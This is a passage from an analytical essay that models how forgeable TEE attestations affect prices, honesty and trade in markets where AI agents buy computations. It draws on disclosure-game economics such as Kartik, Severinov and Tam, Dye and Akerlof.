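The equilibrium also puts sellers that can't or won't forge at a disadvantage, because buyers expect every seller to exaggerate. At k = 4, a seller with t = 0.5 would have to forge an attestation to 0.74 to be priced correctly, since a genuine one would get it only $28.

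The worst mismatch is that a forged signature costs the same however big the lie is. Unless buyers are likely to notice the difference in quality, a forger has no reason to stop at a modest exaggeration.

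## When every lie costs the same

When every lie costs the same, buyers can still learn something from attestations, but they learn it about different sellers than in Kartik's model.

### Who forges and whom buyers believe

The equilibrium below is a new calculation, not a published result. Seller quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and competing buyers pay the expected quality. A true attestation is free. Any seller can buy a false one for φ, measured as a fraction of the stake, whatever it claims. Because φ averages the one-time forgery cost over many deals, a seller's quality has to be the same in all of them. A seller's payoff is the price it gets minus any forgery cost. Buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst quality, so no seller gains by staying silent.

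Because all forgeries cost the same, a seller who forges chooses whichever claim fetches the highest price, v. Every forged claim therefore fetches v.

If nobody forged a claim x above v, only sellers with quality x would make it, and buyers would pay x. That is impossible, because v is the highest price anyone pays. So some sellers must forge each claim above v, and each such claim fetches exactly v. Claims below v fetch less, so nobody forges them, and buyers believe them and pay the quality claimed.

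A seller of quality t can attest honestly and get the lower of t and v, or forge a claim above v and get v − φ.

- Sellers below v − φ forge, because the truth would earn them less.
- Sellers between v − φ and v attest honestly, and buyers believe them.
- Sellers above v also attest honestly, since a forgery would fetch the same price and cost φ. They get only v.

To find v, note that buyers can't tell the forgers from the best sellers and pay v to both. This price equals the average quality of the two groups together, so what buyers overpay the forgers must equal what they underpay the best sellers. They overpay the worst forger by v and the best forger by φ, which averages (v + φ)/2 over a share v − φ of all sellers. They underpay the best sellers by amounts between 0 and 1 − v, which averages (1 − v)/2 over a share 1 − v. Therefore

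(v − φ)(v + φ)/2 = (1 − v)²/2

v² − φ² = 1 − 2v + v²

v = (1 + φ²)/2

The share of sellers who forge is v − φ, which equals (1 − φ)²/2. The qualities that buyers believe span a range of width φ, which contains a fraction φ of the sellers because types are spread evenly.

If a forgery costs $20 in a market with a $100 stake, φ is 0.2 and v is 0.52. The worst 32 percent of sellers forge, sell for $52 and keep $32 after paying for the forgery. The next 20 percent attest honestly and get what their computations are worth. The top 48 percent also attest honestly but get $52 each, even for a computation worth $100.

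The formula gives the two classic results at the extreme values of φ. At φ = 0, v is 0.5 and every seller gets $50, as with cheap talk. At φ = 1, v is 1, nobody forges, and buyers learn every seller's quality, as with hard evidence.

### How forgers spread over the high claims

The argument requires every claim above v to fetch the same price, although the honest sellers who make those claims differ in quality. Prices can be equal if forgers favor the highest claims.

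Suppose again that φ is 0.2, and that each forger picks among the high claims at random, using the same odds as every other forger. Forgers' qualities run from 0 to 0.32, so those behind any claim have an average quality of 0.16, which is 0.36 below the price. An honest seller at x has a quality x − 0.52 above the price. For the average quality behind each claim to equal the price, there must be (x − 0.52)/0.36 forgers claiming x for each honest seller at x. That is two forgers for every three honest sellers at x = 0.76, and four for every three at x = 1. The average over the whole range is two thirds of a forger per honest seller. Since 48 percent of sellers are honest sellers in that range, the forgers needed are exactly the 32 percent of sellers who forge.

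For other values of φ, the number of forgers per honest seller is 2(x − v)/(v + φ), and the total again equals v − φ. Forgers have no reason to change their claims, because every high claim pays them the same. If too many of them claimed t = 1, the price for that claim would fall below $52 and some would switch.

Four out of seven attestations to the best quality are then forgeries. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) remark in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* that a deed to a house proves that the person named on it has either owned the house or acquired a forged document. Likewise, an attestation above the price ceiling proves only that the claim is true or that the seller paid φ.

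Other equilibria are possible if buyers hold strange beliefs. For instance, if buyers believed that anyone who attests to 0.9 is selling something worthless, genuine sellers at 0.9 would have to forge some other claim. Kartik's rule for unexpected claims excludes this, because the type most willing to attest to 0.9 is the genuine seller, who can do so without paying for a forgery.

### How much buyers learn

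Buyers learn less than the share of believed sellers suggests. Without attestations they would value every computation at 0.5, with an average squared error of 1/12. With attestations, the error is zero for the believed sellers. The forgers and the best sellers together contribute

(v³ − φ³)/3 + (1 − v)³/3

Substituting the formula for v turns this into (1 − 4φ³ + 3φ⁴)/12, so attestations remove a fraction 4φ³ − 3φ⁴ of the buyers' uncertainty.

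| φ | Price ceiling | Forge | Honest, believed | Honest, underpaid | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | $52 | 32% | 20% | 48% | 3% |
| 0.5 | $62.50 | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% | 31% |
| 0.8 | $82 | 2% | 80% | 18% | 82% |
| 1 | $100 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At φ = 0.2, buyers believe a fifth of sellers, but their uncertainty falls by only about 3 percent. Those sellers are worth between $32 and $52, so $50 was already a fair guess. Buyers would learn the most from sellers at the two ends of the scale, but those sellers pool.

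Small forgery costs also raise the price ceiling only slightly. For a hundred deals at a stake of $1,000, where φ came to 0.30, the ceiling is $545, compared with $500 if forging were free. If the forger pays only for equipment, φ is 0.11 and the ceiling is $506.

Making forgery slightly more expensive can increase what sellers waste on it, because fewer sellers forge but each forger pays more. Average spending per seller is φ(1 − φ)²/2 of the stake. It rises to a peak of about $7.40 in a $100 market when φ is one third, then falls.

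Some of these numbers depend on the even spread of types. With any other spread, the range of believed qualities still has width φ, but it may contain more or fewer sellers. Overpayments still grow with v and underpayments still shrink, so they balance at only one price, which is the ceiling. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a similar condition in Dye's 1985 model of sellers who may have no evidence to show. In that model, the price paid to silent sellers must equal their average quality, and only one price meets this condition.

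### The reverse of Kartik's pattern

In Kartik's equilibrium, the worst sellers separate and the best ones pool. With a flat cost of lying, the worst sellers join the best in the pool and only the middle separates. The outcomes differ because the worst sellers, who have the most to gain from passing for the best, face the highest cost for that lie in Kartik's model but the same cost as everyone else when the cost is flat.

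The lies also differ from those in Kartik's model, where almost every seller exaggerates, many of them slightly. With a flat cost, small lies aren't worthwhile, because nobody would pay $20 to raise a price by $5. Every forger has a true quality below v − φ and claims one above v, so every lie is bigger than φ. Because forgers only claim qualities above v, a buyer's agent can trust an attestation to middling quality more than one to the best.

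Kartik's main example uses squared payoffs, so it can't be compared directly with these figures, where the seller's payoff is money. If his model also uses money payoffs, buyers learn nothing from attestations when the biggest lie costs $50, whereas a flat cost of $50 lets them believe half the sellers. When the biggest lie costs $100, only sellers below about 0.30 separate in his model, whereas a flat cost of $100 stops all forgery. For a given cost of the biggest lie, buyers are therefore better off with a flat cost, because small lies cost just as much. This helps buyers little when a key has been stolen, because the flat cost per signature may then be a few cents.

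Coarse grades can make every seller honest in Kartik's model, but they don't when the cost of lying is flat. If the market offers only computations worth $0, $50 and $100, a seller of the worst grade could still gain $100 by claiming the best one if buyers believed it, so complete honesty still requires φ = 1. If φ is 0.2 and the grades are equally common, every seller of the worst grade forges an attestation to t = 1, and buyers pay $50 for the best grade, the same as for the middle one.

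### Flat costs when the buyer can make promises

Severinov and Tam (2019), in *Screening Under Fixed Cost of Misrepresentation*, analyze a cost of lying that does not depend on the size of the lie. They argue that manufacturing favorable evidence may take the same effort however far it departs from the truth. A liar who is caught may also permanently lose future business. This fits a forger whom buyers catch through its key, for example because one chip attests for too many servers, since they would cut it off whatever it had claimed.

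Severinov and Tam's model reverses the roles. A monopolist doesn't know how much a customer values its product, and any lie about that value costs the customer the same amount, C. The firm commits in advance to a menu of quantities and prices. They prove that nobody lies under the most profitable menu. If the firm's plan led some customers to lie, it could let them report truthfully, give them the same quantity and charge them C more. They would be no worse off, because they would save the cost of lying, and the firm would earn more.

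The same trick would work on attestations if a buyer could commit to prices in advance. At φ = 0.2, a worthless seller spends $20 on a forgery and keeps $32. A buyer who promised $32 for an honest attestation to t = 0 would leave that seller just as well off and save $20. A break-even buyer could use the savings to promise at least $40 for any true attestation and up to $60 for the best. No seller would then gain by forging, and the buyer would learn every seller's quality. In general, the highest price is (1 + φ)/2 with promises and (1 + φ²)/2 without them.

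So the forgery in the calculation depends on buyers paying only the value they expect to receive. That is probably the right assumption for competing buyers' agents, since none of them would knowingly pay $40 for a worthless computation. Promising to do so would also attract sellers of worthless computations.

The two models agree on small lies. Severinov and Tam show that no customer is tempted to imitate someone with a similar value, because the gain would be less than C. In their worked example, values run from 0 to 1 and a customer of value θ gets θq − q²/2 from a quantity q. At C = 0.15, the keenest customer is tempted to pose as someone at 0.74, but not as someone at 0.99. The firm gives customers at both ends the efficient quantity and gives less to those between about 0.23 and 0.74. Once C reaches 0.25, no customer is tempted to lie, and the firm can sell everyone the efficient quantity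 and keep the whole surplus. The special treatment of the middle doesn't confirm the pattern among sellers, though, because these customers want to understate their values and those in the middle do worse as a result.

Lacker and Weinberg (1989) started the work on contracts with falsification costs in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*. In their model, two parties share a risk, and one of them can falsify the outcome at a cost. For a broad class of cost functions, the best contract that prevents falsification is flat over low outcomes and then rises less than one for one. They also find that the best contract overall may have to tolerate some falsification, although none occurs at the highest outcomes. This qualifies the hope that commitment always removes forgery. Severinov and Tam place the paper among models where bigger lies cost more, so it neither supports nor contradicts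 the formula for v.

### Costly truth and cheap fabrication

True attestations aren't always free. *Costly Evidence Production and the Limits of Verifiability* (Bull, 2008) studies contracts in which both parties know the facts but must pay to show evidence to a court. This cost can sometimes prevent efficient outcomes and sometimes help achieve them. Bull's model doesn't cover forgery, but it raises the question of how an honest seller's costs would affect the price ceiling.

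If a true attestation costs h and a false one costs φ in total, an honest seller in the middle keeps t − h, so forging becomes attractive to somewhat better sellers. The same algebra gives v = (1 + (φ − h)²)/2, as long as h is below φ and buyers still treat silence as the worst news. Only the gap between the two costs matters. At φ = 0.2, charging $5 for a true attestation lowers the share of sellers who are believed from 20 to 15 percent and raises the share who forge from 32 to 36 percent. A chip maker or cloud company that charged for attestations would make them less credible, unless forgers had to pay the charge on top of their other costs.

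*Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2022) comes closest to a disclosure game with low-cost forgery. The sender shows evidence, each piece of which rules out one state of the world, and can also fabricate it at a small cost. The sender cares almost entirely about the receiver's action and hardly at all about the truth. Informative cheap talk with such a sender is fragile because it requires the sender to be exactly indifferent between messages, and any small quirk in the sender's preferences would break that indifference. Barton proves that a slight cost of fabrication can make the communication robust, as long as the pattern of which messages the sender uses in which states contains no loops.

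This result is more encouraging than the formula for v only when communication is already possible as cheap talk, usually because the receiver randomizes between a few actions. In that case, even a tiny cost of fabrication preserves communication. A seller that just wants the highest price can't communicate through cheap talk, so the information its attestations carry goes to zero as φ does, as the table shows.

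Barton also considers a sender for whom all lies about a given state are equally costly. The only robust patterns are then those in which the sender uses just one message falsely or lies in just one state. Both results concern a finite number of states and vanishingly small costs, so they don't apply directly to a continuous scale of quality. But they suggest that the exact spread of forgers over the high claims is fragile, since many types there tell many different lies. The price ceiling is probably less fragile, because it depends on which sellers forge and hardly at all on which high claim each one picks.

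### Inspection and detection

A similar three-part pattern appears when the receiver checks claims itself. In *Essays in the economics of costly misrepresentation*, Tam lets the receiver pay to inspect whether a claim is true. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, the top types make precise, truthful claims, the bottom types copy them, and the receiver inspects these claims at random. The middle types make truthful but vague claims, which the receiver never inspects. This supports the idea that buyers should be suspicious of the highest claims. However, inspection is the deterrent in Tam's model, so the model doesn't test the formula for v.

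Detecting lies may not deter them if lying carries no penalty. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models a sender who commits to a policy on when to lie and a receiver who learns of each lie with a fixed probability. In their example, politicians always want a war, but voters want one only when it would be good for them. Occasional fact-checking makes an unflagged claim that "war is good" more credible, so the politicians can make the claim falsely more often and still be believed. As long as detection is weak, this extra lying completely cancels the benefit of fact-checking to voters.

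Raising φ has the opposite effect on forgers and always reduces their share of sellers, for example from 32 percent at φ = 0.2 to 12.5 percent at φ = 0.5. Min and Ederer's sender doesn't mind being caught and, unlike the sellers in the calculation, can commit to a lying policy. A buyers' system for flagging forgeries would therefore work better if flagged sellers also lost their deposit or future business.

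### Flat and rising costs together

Experiments with people don't settle which kind of cost is more realistic. Severinov and Tam read the work of Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel as evidence that the distance between the report and the truth matters little. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Hilbig and Hessler, in which people became less willing to lie as the required distortion grew. They conclude that real lying costs probably have both a fixed and a variable part.

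A forger may face both a flat fee and a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, and the two deter forgery much better together than separately. Suppose buyers believe every attestation, and a lie of size d costs a flat fee plus 100kd² dollars in expected penalties. Before the fee, the forger gains 100d − 100kd² dollars. For k of at least 0.5, this gain is largest at d = 1/(2k), where it equals 25/k dollars. Any flat fee at least that large makes universal honesty an equilibrium.

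At k = 1, a flat fee of $25 is enough. The fee would have to be $100 if there were no penalty, and the penalty alone would not be enough at any value of k.

In the $100 market, this penalty would raise the number of deals a forger needs to recover a $20,000 outlay from 203 to 834.

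## When only some provers can forge

So far we have assumed that every seller can forge at a cost of φ. In practice most can't, because they lack the skill or own a chip that nobody has broken. Let the compromised share, q, be the fraction of sellers who can forge at this cost, and suppose that it is the same at every quality. Buyers know q, but not which sellers can forge.

### The ceiling with a compromised share

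The equilibrium keeps its shape, except that a seller below v − φ now forges only if it can. The price ceiling v still settles where the overpayment to forgers equals the underpayment to the best sellers. Only a fraction q of the low-quality sellers now forge, so the overpayment shrinks to q times its old size, while the formula for the underpayment stays the same:

q(v − φ)(v + φ)/2 = (1 − v)²/2

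(1 − v)² = q(v² − φ²)

At q = 1 this gives (1 + φ²)/2, the ceiling when everyone can forge. At q = 0 or φ = 1 the ceiling is 1 and buyers learn everything. If forgery is free, taking square roots gives 1 − v = v√q, so

v = 1/(1 + √q)

For any q below 1, the full solution is v = (1 − √(q(1 − (1 − q)φ²)))/(1 − q). In the $100 market it gives these ceilings:

| Sellers able to forge | Free forgery | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.5 |
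|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $99.01 | $99.03 | $99.14 |
| 1% | $90.91 | $91.11 | $92.25 |
| 10% | $75.97 | $76.61 | $80.18 |
| 50% | $58.58 | $60.00 | $67.71 |
| 100% | $50.00 | $52.00 | $62.50 |

A compromised share of 1 percent lowers the best price by 9 percent because forgers concentrate on the top claims, where few honest sellers dilute them. When forgery is free, there are √q forgers for every honest seller above the ceiling, or one for every ten at q = 0.01. At the very top the ratio doubles to one for every five, so one in six attestations to t = 1 is forged.

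Raising φ from 0 to 0.2 at q = 0.01 lifts the ceiling by only 20 cents, because a $20 fee deters only forgers whose true quality is within $20 of the ceiling, and their lies do the least damage. Halving q to 0.005 lifts the ceiling to $93.40. With q still at 0.01, a forgery would have to cost about $66 to have the same effect. When few sellers can forge, the number of forgers matters much more to buyers than the cost of each forgery.

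### Who pays for the forgers

Suppose the market has 10,000 sellers, 1 percent can forge, and forgery is free. About 91 of them forge, and each gets $45.45 more than its computation is worth on average. These gains total about $4,130, all of it lost by the 909 honest sellers above the ceiling, whose computations are worth the most. They lose $4.55 each on average, and the one with the most valuable computation loses $9.09. Buyers break even, and honest sellers below the ceiling lose nothing. Attestations still remove about 97 percent of the buyers' uncertainty, so the total harm is small.

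The square-root result depends on quality being spread evenly, which makes sellers near the top scarce. If the market instead has three equally common grades, worth $0, $50 and $100, a third of sellers honestly claim the top grade. If 1 percent of sellers can forge for free, a seller who claims the top grade still gets $98.53. A market in which many sellers run the same leading model is probably closer to this case.

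But q probably varies with quality. The worst sellers gain the most from a stolen key, so they have the most reason to get one. If all of the 1 percent who can forge sell worthless computations, the ceiling in the evenly spread market falls to about $87. A buyer's agent should therefore estimate q among bad sellers rather than among all sellers.

### Honest senders and detected lies

Economists have studied senders who are honest by nature, like the sellers in this market who can't forge. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) models a sender who tells the truth with some probability whatever the incentives, and a receiver who may take messages at face value. Kartik points out that honest senders ensure every message is sent, so the model needs no assumption about what receivers would believe after an unexpected one. When everyone could forge,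 strange beliefs about a claim of 0.9 could support other equilibria. Now some sellers at 0.9 can only claim 0.9, so here too every claim is sent, and buyers have to take those sellers into account when pricing it.

Chen also finds that a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action. This can happen with attestations if some buyers' agents accept any valid signature. Suppose each seller meets one buyer at random, and a tenth of buyers pay the full claimed value. Forgers then prefer t = 1 until so many of them claim it that skeptical buyers discount it. For forgers to be indifferent between claims above the ceiling, the price skeptical buyers pay has to fall by about 11 cents for each extra dollar of claimed quality, so skeptical buyers would pay least for the highest of these claims.

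Other models let the receiver catch some lies. *Communication with Detectable Deceit*, by Dziuda and Salas (2018), comes closest to the calculation here. According to Sadakane and Tam's *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (2022), a false message in that model looks inconsistent to the receiver with a fixed probability. The lowest types claim to be among the highest, and everyone else tells the truth. The receiver treats every unflagged high claim as if it came from the bottom of the high range, which creates a price ceiling. The deterrent differs from the one here because liars pay no fee and risk only being taken for one of the worst types.

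To apply the model to the running example, suppose every seller can forge for free and buyers spot half of the forgeries before they name a price. The ceiling is then $60, and the worst 40 percent of sellers forge. Buyers pay a seller they catch $20, the average worth of a forger. A seller worth $40 is indifferent between forging and not forging, since a forgery would bring it $60 or $20 with equal chances. If only 1 percent of sellers can forge, the same detection rate raises the ceiling from $90.91 to $93.75.

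Suppose instead that the check reveals a caught seller's exact quality. Buyers learn more from catching a forger, but the ceiling falls slightly, to $93.40. A caught forger now gets the price that honesty would have brought, so every seller below the ceiling who can forge loses nothing by trying. Sadakane and Tam prove a stronger result for receivers who pay for each inspection: they do better with a test that only exposes lies than with an equally expensive one that reveals the truth. In the receiver's best equilibrium, the information from inspections is worth exactly what the inspections cost, and the whole benefit comes from the lies that the threat of inspection deters.

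That threat is weak when forgers are rare. Sadakane and Tam note that a receiver won't pay to inspect a message that is very likely to be true. When forgery is free and q is 1 percent, inspecting a claim above the ceiling saves a buyer $4.13 on average. When q is one in 10,000, it saves about 49 cents. If an inspection costs a dollar, the buyer would never inspect in the second case, and the few forgers could keep forging.

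In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for a different kind of prover. If the prover wants only slightly more than the truth would bring, by an amount b, detection can make every type honest, even when the receiver catches fewer than half of all lies. Catching nearly all of them can be worse. A liar faces a gamble between the response to a believed claim and the response to a detected lie. The receiver knows only that a detected claim is false, so it must respond to every such liar in the same way. For the type that likes the gamble best, the expected loss from lying is π(1 − π) times the squared gap between the two responses, where π is the chance of detection, while the loss from honesty is b². When π is close to 0 or 1, the outcome of the gamble is nearly certain, and some type prefers it to honesty. With π close to 1, that type lies in order to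 be caught, but Balbuzanov shows that vague messages solve this problem.

None of this can make a price-seeking seller fully honest. Balbuzanov's result requires b to be at most 1/4. That covers the seller's agent that wanted to run a model 0.1 too large, but not an agent that wants the highest price at every quality. Min and Ederer likewise find no fully revealing equilibrium when the two sides have no common interest.

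### Provers with nothing to show

In Dye's 1985 model, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, nobody can lie but some provers have no evidence. Let u be the share of sellers without a TEE, and let s be the price that buyers pay a silent seller. A seller with a TEE attests only if its quality is above s. Buyers therefore overpay every silent or chipless seller below s and underpay the chipless ones above it. The two amounts balance when

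s² = u(1 − s)²

which gives s = √u/(1 + √u). This is the free-forgery formula upside down. A few sellers who can fake good news pull down the price of the best claim, and a few who can't prove good news pull up the price of silence, by exactly the same amount. If 1 percent of sellers have no TEE, a silent seller gets $9.09. If half have none, it gets $41.42.

Both problems can occur together. Suppose half of all sellers lack a TEE, 1 percent of sellers hold stolen keys that work without one, and forgery is free. A seller who stays silent still gets $41.42, but the highest price an attestation can bring falls from $90.91 to $87.66, because only about half as many honest sellers can attest to high quality alongside the forgers. Buyers learn a seller's exact quality only if it lies between those two prices. If more honest sellers had TEEs, the attestations of those who already have one would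 be more credible.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model all such obstacles as a disclosure cost that only the sender knows. Dye's model is the case in which this cost is either zero or infinite. The compromised share has the same structure, but for lies instead of disclosures, since forging costs φ for a fraction q of sellers and an infinite amount for the rest. The equation for the ceiling extends to any mixture of forging costs if (1 − v)² is set equal to the average of v² − φ² over all sellers, with sellers whose φ is above v counted as zero.

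The ceiling then depends on how widely forgery costs are spread as well as on their average. If every forgery costs $50, the ceiling is $62.50. If half of sellers forge for free and the other half would have to pay $100, the average is still $50, but the ceiling drops to $58.58. Bertomeu and colleagues find a similar effect for the cost of telling the truth, where more uncertainty about the cost reduces disclosure when that uncertainty is already large. A small spread in forgery costs can instead raise the ceiling. Replacing a cost of $20 for everyone with an even mix of $0 and $40 raises it from $52 to $54.

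Large spreads in cost may be common. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies whose managers could forecast earnings. Managers often disclosed bad news, which neither a single known cost nor a simple lack of information can explain. The estimated spread of the cost was more than twice its mean. Forgery costs probably vary at least as much, since one seller may have a vulnerable server in its own office while another would have to bribe its way into a data center.

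### When a whole chip generation fails

Stolen keys compromise one machine at a time, but a design flaw compromises every machine in a generation. Before anyone knows whether such a flaw exists, the two risks affect prices the same way, because buyers pay the expected worth of an attestation, which depends only on the expected value of q. If forgery is free, the ceiling is $90.91 whether it is certain that 1 percent of chips are compromised or there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are.

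For a buyer's agent that makes many purchases, a common flaw is far worse than scattered thefts. When thefts are scattered, the agent's losses on forged attestations and its gains on underpriced ones cancel out. A common flaw leaves it with a small gain in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case, every seller claims a quality above the ceiling, and the agent pays $90.91 each time for computations worth $50 on average. Buying from more sellers doesn't help unless they use different chips.

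Consider a flaw in an older chip generation with 10,000 sellers. A forgery costs $20, and a newer generation is unaffected.

| Stage | Able to forge on older chips | Price of the best attestation, older chips | Average worth of computations sold at that price | Price of the best attestation, newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discovery | 0.01% | $99 | $99 | $99 |
| Only forgers know | 1% | $99 | $73 | $99 |
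| After publication | 100% | $52 | $52 | $99 |

In the middle stage, 100 sellers know about the flaw and 79 of them find it worth using. Only 97 honest sellers have qualities above the $99 ceiling, so nearly half of the attestations at that price are forged. Informed buyers would have paid at most $91. A buyer's agent could notice that the number of sellers claiming the best quality almost doubles, but it might attribute the increase to better models.

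Publishing the attack ends the overpayment and lets everyone else forge too. Forgers who knew about it early lose their advantage, and a worthless seller who couldn't forge before now nets $32. An honest seller of the best computation loses $47, although its own chip has never signed anything false. The last row is a worst case because some owners won't or can't use a published attack. If half can use it, the ceiling is $60.

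The price buyers pay sellers with older chips may fall further as good sellers switch to newer ones. If a newer chip costs the equivalent of $20 per deal, every seller worth more than about $48 switches, and the best attestation from an older chip earns its seller only about $28. As switching becomes cheaper, that amount approaches the $20 cost of a forgery. This assumes that buyers can tell the generations apart, as they can from AMD's separate root keys. If they couldn't, and half the market used the older chips, honest owners of newer ones would get $60.

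The secret stage can last a long time. Downfall, a flaw affecting many of Intel's Xeon processors, stayed under embargo for nearly 12 months before its publication in 2023, according to Flashbots, a research organization that works on the Ethereum blockchain. Flashbots adds that outsiders can't easily tell whether hackers found the flaw independently and used it first. Researchers keep flaws secret so that manufacturers can prepare a fix. Usually few people know about them, but the table shows that 1 percent of sellers is enough to do considerable damage. A buyer's agent that pays $99 on a day without bad news is assuming that no more than about one seller in 10,000 knows of a flaw it doesn't.

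The release of a fix does not always lower q, either. CyberLink's PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs, relied on SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, PowerDVD accepted machines with known vulnerabilities because requiring customers to update their firmware was impractical. The researchers ran it on an outdated machine and extracted the attestation keys. When a receiver accepts outdated machines, the compromised share includes everyone who owns one.

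### Counting compromised machines

Buyers have to estimate q from the forgeries they find, and the signature scheme determines how much they can learn from each one. Suppose they audit 1,000 deals, each with a different seller, and find ten forged attestations. With per-device keys, they can see whether the ten came from one chip or from ten. If they came from one chip, a single thief may be supplying ten sellers, and the rest of the market may be free of forgeries. If they came from ten chips of the same generation, buyers should suspect a design flaw and revise q for every chip of that generation. Per-device keys can therefore help buyers notice a secret flaw before anyone publishes it.

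In their anonymous mode, Intel's older group signatures make the two cases look identical, so buyers can learn little from the ten forgeries about how many chips are broken. Decipher's *What IT Needs to Know About Foreshadow* quotes the Foreshadow researchers' warning that one compromised machine was enough to "erode trust in the entire SGX ecosystem".

Per-device keys give only a lower bound on q, because an audit misses any forgery whose output looks good enough. They also help only buyers who compare records with each other. If a hundred buyers' agents each encounter a stolen key once and don't share their records, they learn no more about q than they would with group signatures.

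## What forgery does to a negotiation

So far every seller has sold, even the honest owner of the best computation, who gets $52 for something worth $100. Real sellers have costs and can refuse. When they refuse, forgery also prevents deals that would have benefited both sides.

### When good sellers walk away

Suppose a computation worth t to the buyer costs the seller λt to run, where λ is below 1. Every sale is then worth making, but a seller who refuses to sell saves λt. As before, quality is spread evenly, any seller can forge an attestation for φ, and no attestation sells for more than the price ceiling v.

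With λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.2, the ceiling would be $52 if everyone sold. But sellers above t = 0.65 have costs above $52, up to $80 for the best computation, so they leave. Their exit lowers the average quality behind the high claims, and the ceiling drops to about $36. Sellers above 0.44 then leave too, which lowers the ceiling to about $27, and so on. The ceiling settles at about $21, after every seller above about 0.26 has left.

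At that point the overpayment to forgers again equals the underpayment to honest sellers above the ceiling. Those honest sellers now range only from v to v/λ, the quality at which the running cost equals the price. Therefore

(v² − φ²)/2 = (v/λ − v)²/2

v = φ/√(1 − (1/λ − 1)²)

This calculation is new, like the formula it extends, and holds when λ is above 1/2 and some sellers leave. The best computation still on sale has quality v/λ, or φ/√(2λ − 1). Since a sale of quality t creates a gain of (1 − λ)t, the best computations account for a large part of the possible gains. Trade realizes only a fraction φ²/(2λ − 1) of the possible gains, about 7 percent in the example.

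| φ (at λ = 0.8) | Price ceiling | Best quality sold | Gains from trade kept | Spent on forgeries, as a share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No trade | None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | $10 | 0.13 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | $21 | 0.26 | 7% | 1% |
| 0.5 | $52 | 0.65 | 42% | 8% |
| 0.775 | $80 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | $100 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Everyone trades when evidence is perfect, and nobody trades when there is none. All sellers stay once φ reaches √(2λ − 1), about 0.775 here, but forgers then spend a fifth of the value that trade could create.

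The first row is the used-car market in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers own cars of quality x, spread evenly between 0 and 2. They value a car at x and buyers value it at 3x/2, so λ is 2/3. At any price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The cars on offer therefore have an average quality of p/2 and are worth only 3p/4 to buyers on average, so buyers refuse every price. If both sides knew each car's quality, or neither did, all the cars could be sold. With a forgeable attestation, the market would recover fully only at a φ of about 0.58.

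Akerlof also argues that dishonesty does harm beyond what cheats take from their customers, because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market". In the calculation here, buyers lose nothing on average, so all of the harm is of this second kind, apart from the money spent on forgeries. This harm would also be hard to see. At φ = 0.2, fewer than 1 percent of sellers forge, and about one sale in 40 involves a forged attestation, even though the threat of forgery has driven out three quarters of the sellers. An auditor who found so few forgeries might conclude that they hardly mattered.

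A seller with t = 0.9 can't return to the market by attesting honestly. It would need a price of at least $72, whereas a forger would gain by making the same claim at any price above $21. Under Kartik's rule for unexpected claims, the buyer's agent should therefore suspect the forger.

Whether sellers leave therefore depends heavily on their profit margins. If λ is 1/2 or less, no seller leaves even when forgery is free, because the $50 that every seller gets covers the cost of running the best computation. Sellers of computing time who compete on price probably have much thinner margins than this requires.

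Margins also determine how many forgers a market can tolerate when only some sellers can forge. If forgery is free for a compromised share q, all sellers stay as long as q is at most (1/λ − 1)², which is one seller in 16 at λ = 0.8 and one in 361 at λ = 0.95. Above that share, the ceiling drops to zero and trade stops. If forging is costly, some trade can continue above that share. For example, if 10 percent of sellers can forge at φ = 0.2, the ceiling is about $33 and the market keeps 17 percent of its gains. Actual markets would probably shrink more gradually because sellers' costs differ, but a newly published attack on a common chip could still make a low-margin market collapse.

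### Secrets that attestation can't settle

Negotiations can also fail when nobody doubts the quality of the goods, because buyers can gain by understating what the goods are worth to them and sellers by overstating it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller and one buyer of a single object. Each knows only its own valuation, the valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. They proved that no bargaining rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidizes the deal or someone has to take part at an expected loss.

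If both valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the best rules produce a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least $25 higher than the seller's. This captures about 84 percent of the possible gains. One way to achieve this is for both sides to name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at $50 asks for about $58, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48, so they miss a deal worth $10. The theorem assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader however much money the trader has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is possible if preferences don't depend too strongly on private information.

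Verifiable valuations would remove the obstacle, because nobody could gain by misstating them. Attestation can't verify a valuation directly. It can show that a buyer's agent runs a particular bargaining program and that its owner entered a limit of $60, but not that the owner would refuse to pay $70. Ali and colleagues also find that, in some equilibria, a trader facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer is worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose. So even unforgeable attestation would bring good sellers back to the market but wouldn't end the haggling over price.

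### Showing an invention to a machine that forgets

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling an idea. The investor won't pay without seeing the idea, and after seeing it has no need to pay. *NDAI Agreements* proposes to solve this with a TEE. The inventor's and investor's agents meet inside it, and the inventor's agent reveals the idea. If they agree on a price, the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor, and otherwise it deletes everything.

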